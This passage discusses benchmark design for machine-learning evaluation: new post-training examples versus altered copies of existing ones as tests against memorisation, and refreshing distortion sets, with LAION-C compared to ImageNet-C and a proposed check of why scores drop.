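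Examples created after the model's training ended can rule out memorised answers. They are not necessarily shifted, since a new film review may look like thousands of old ones, and they can't rule out memorisation in later models that train on them. Tests that use altered copies of existing examples rely on a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that a model's answer should change when the evidence does, whatever the model has seen.

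Distortions also need replacing once they are no longer unusual. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that current vision models cope increasingly well with the corruptions of ImageNet-C but score much lower on a new set of distortions. The lower scores alone don't show whether the new distortions are less familiar or just more destructive. To find out, a builder can train a small model on the new distortions and test it on further examples. If it recovers most of its accuracy, the images still contain the evidence needed to classify them, and unfamiliarity explains much of the drop in scores.
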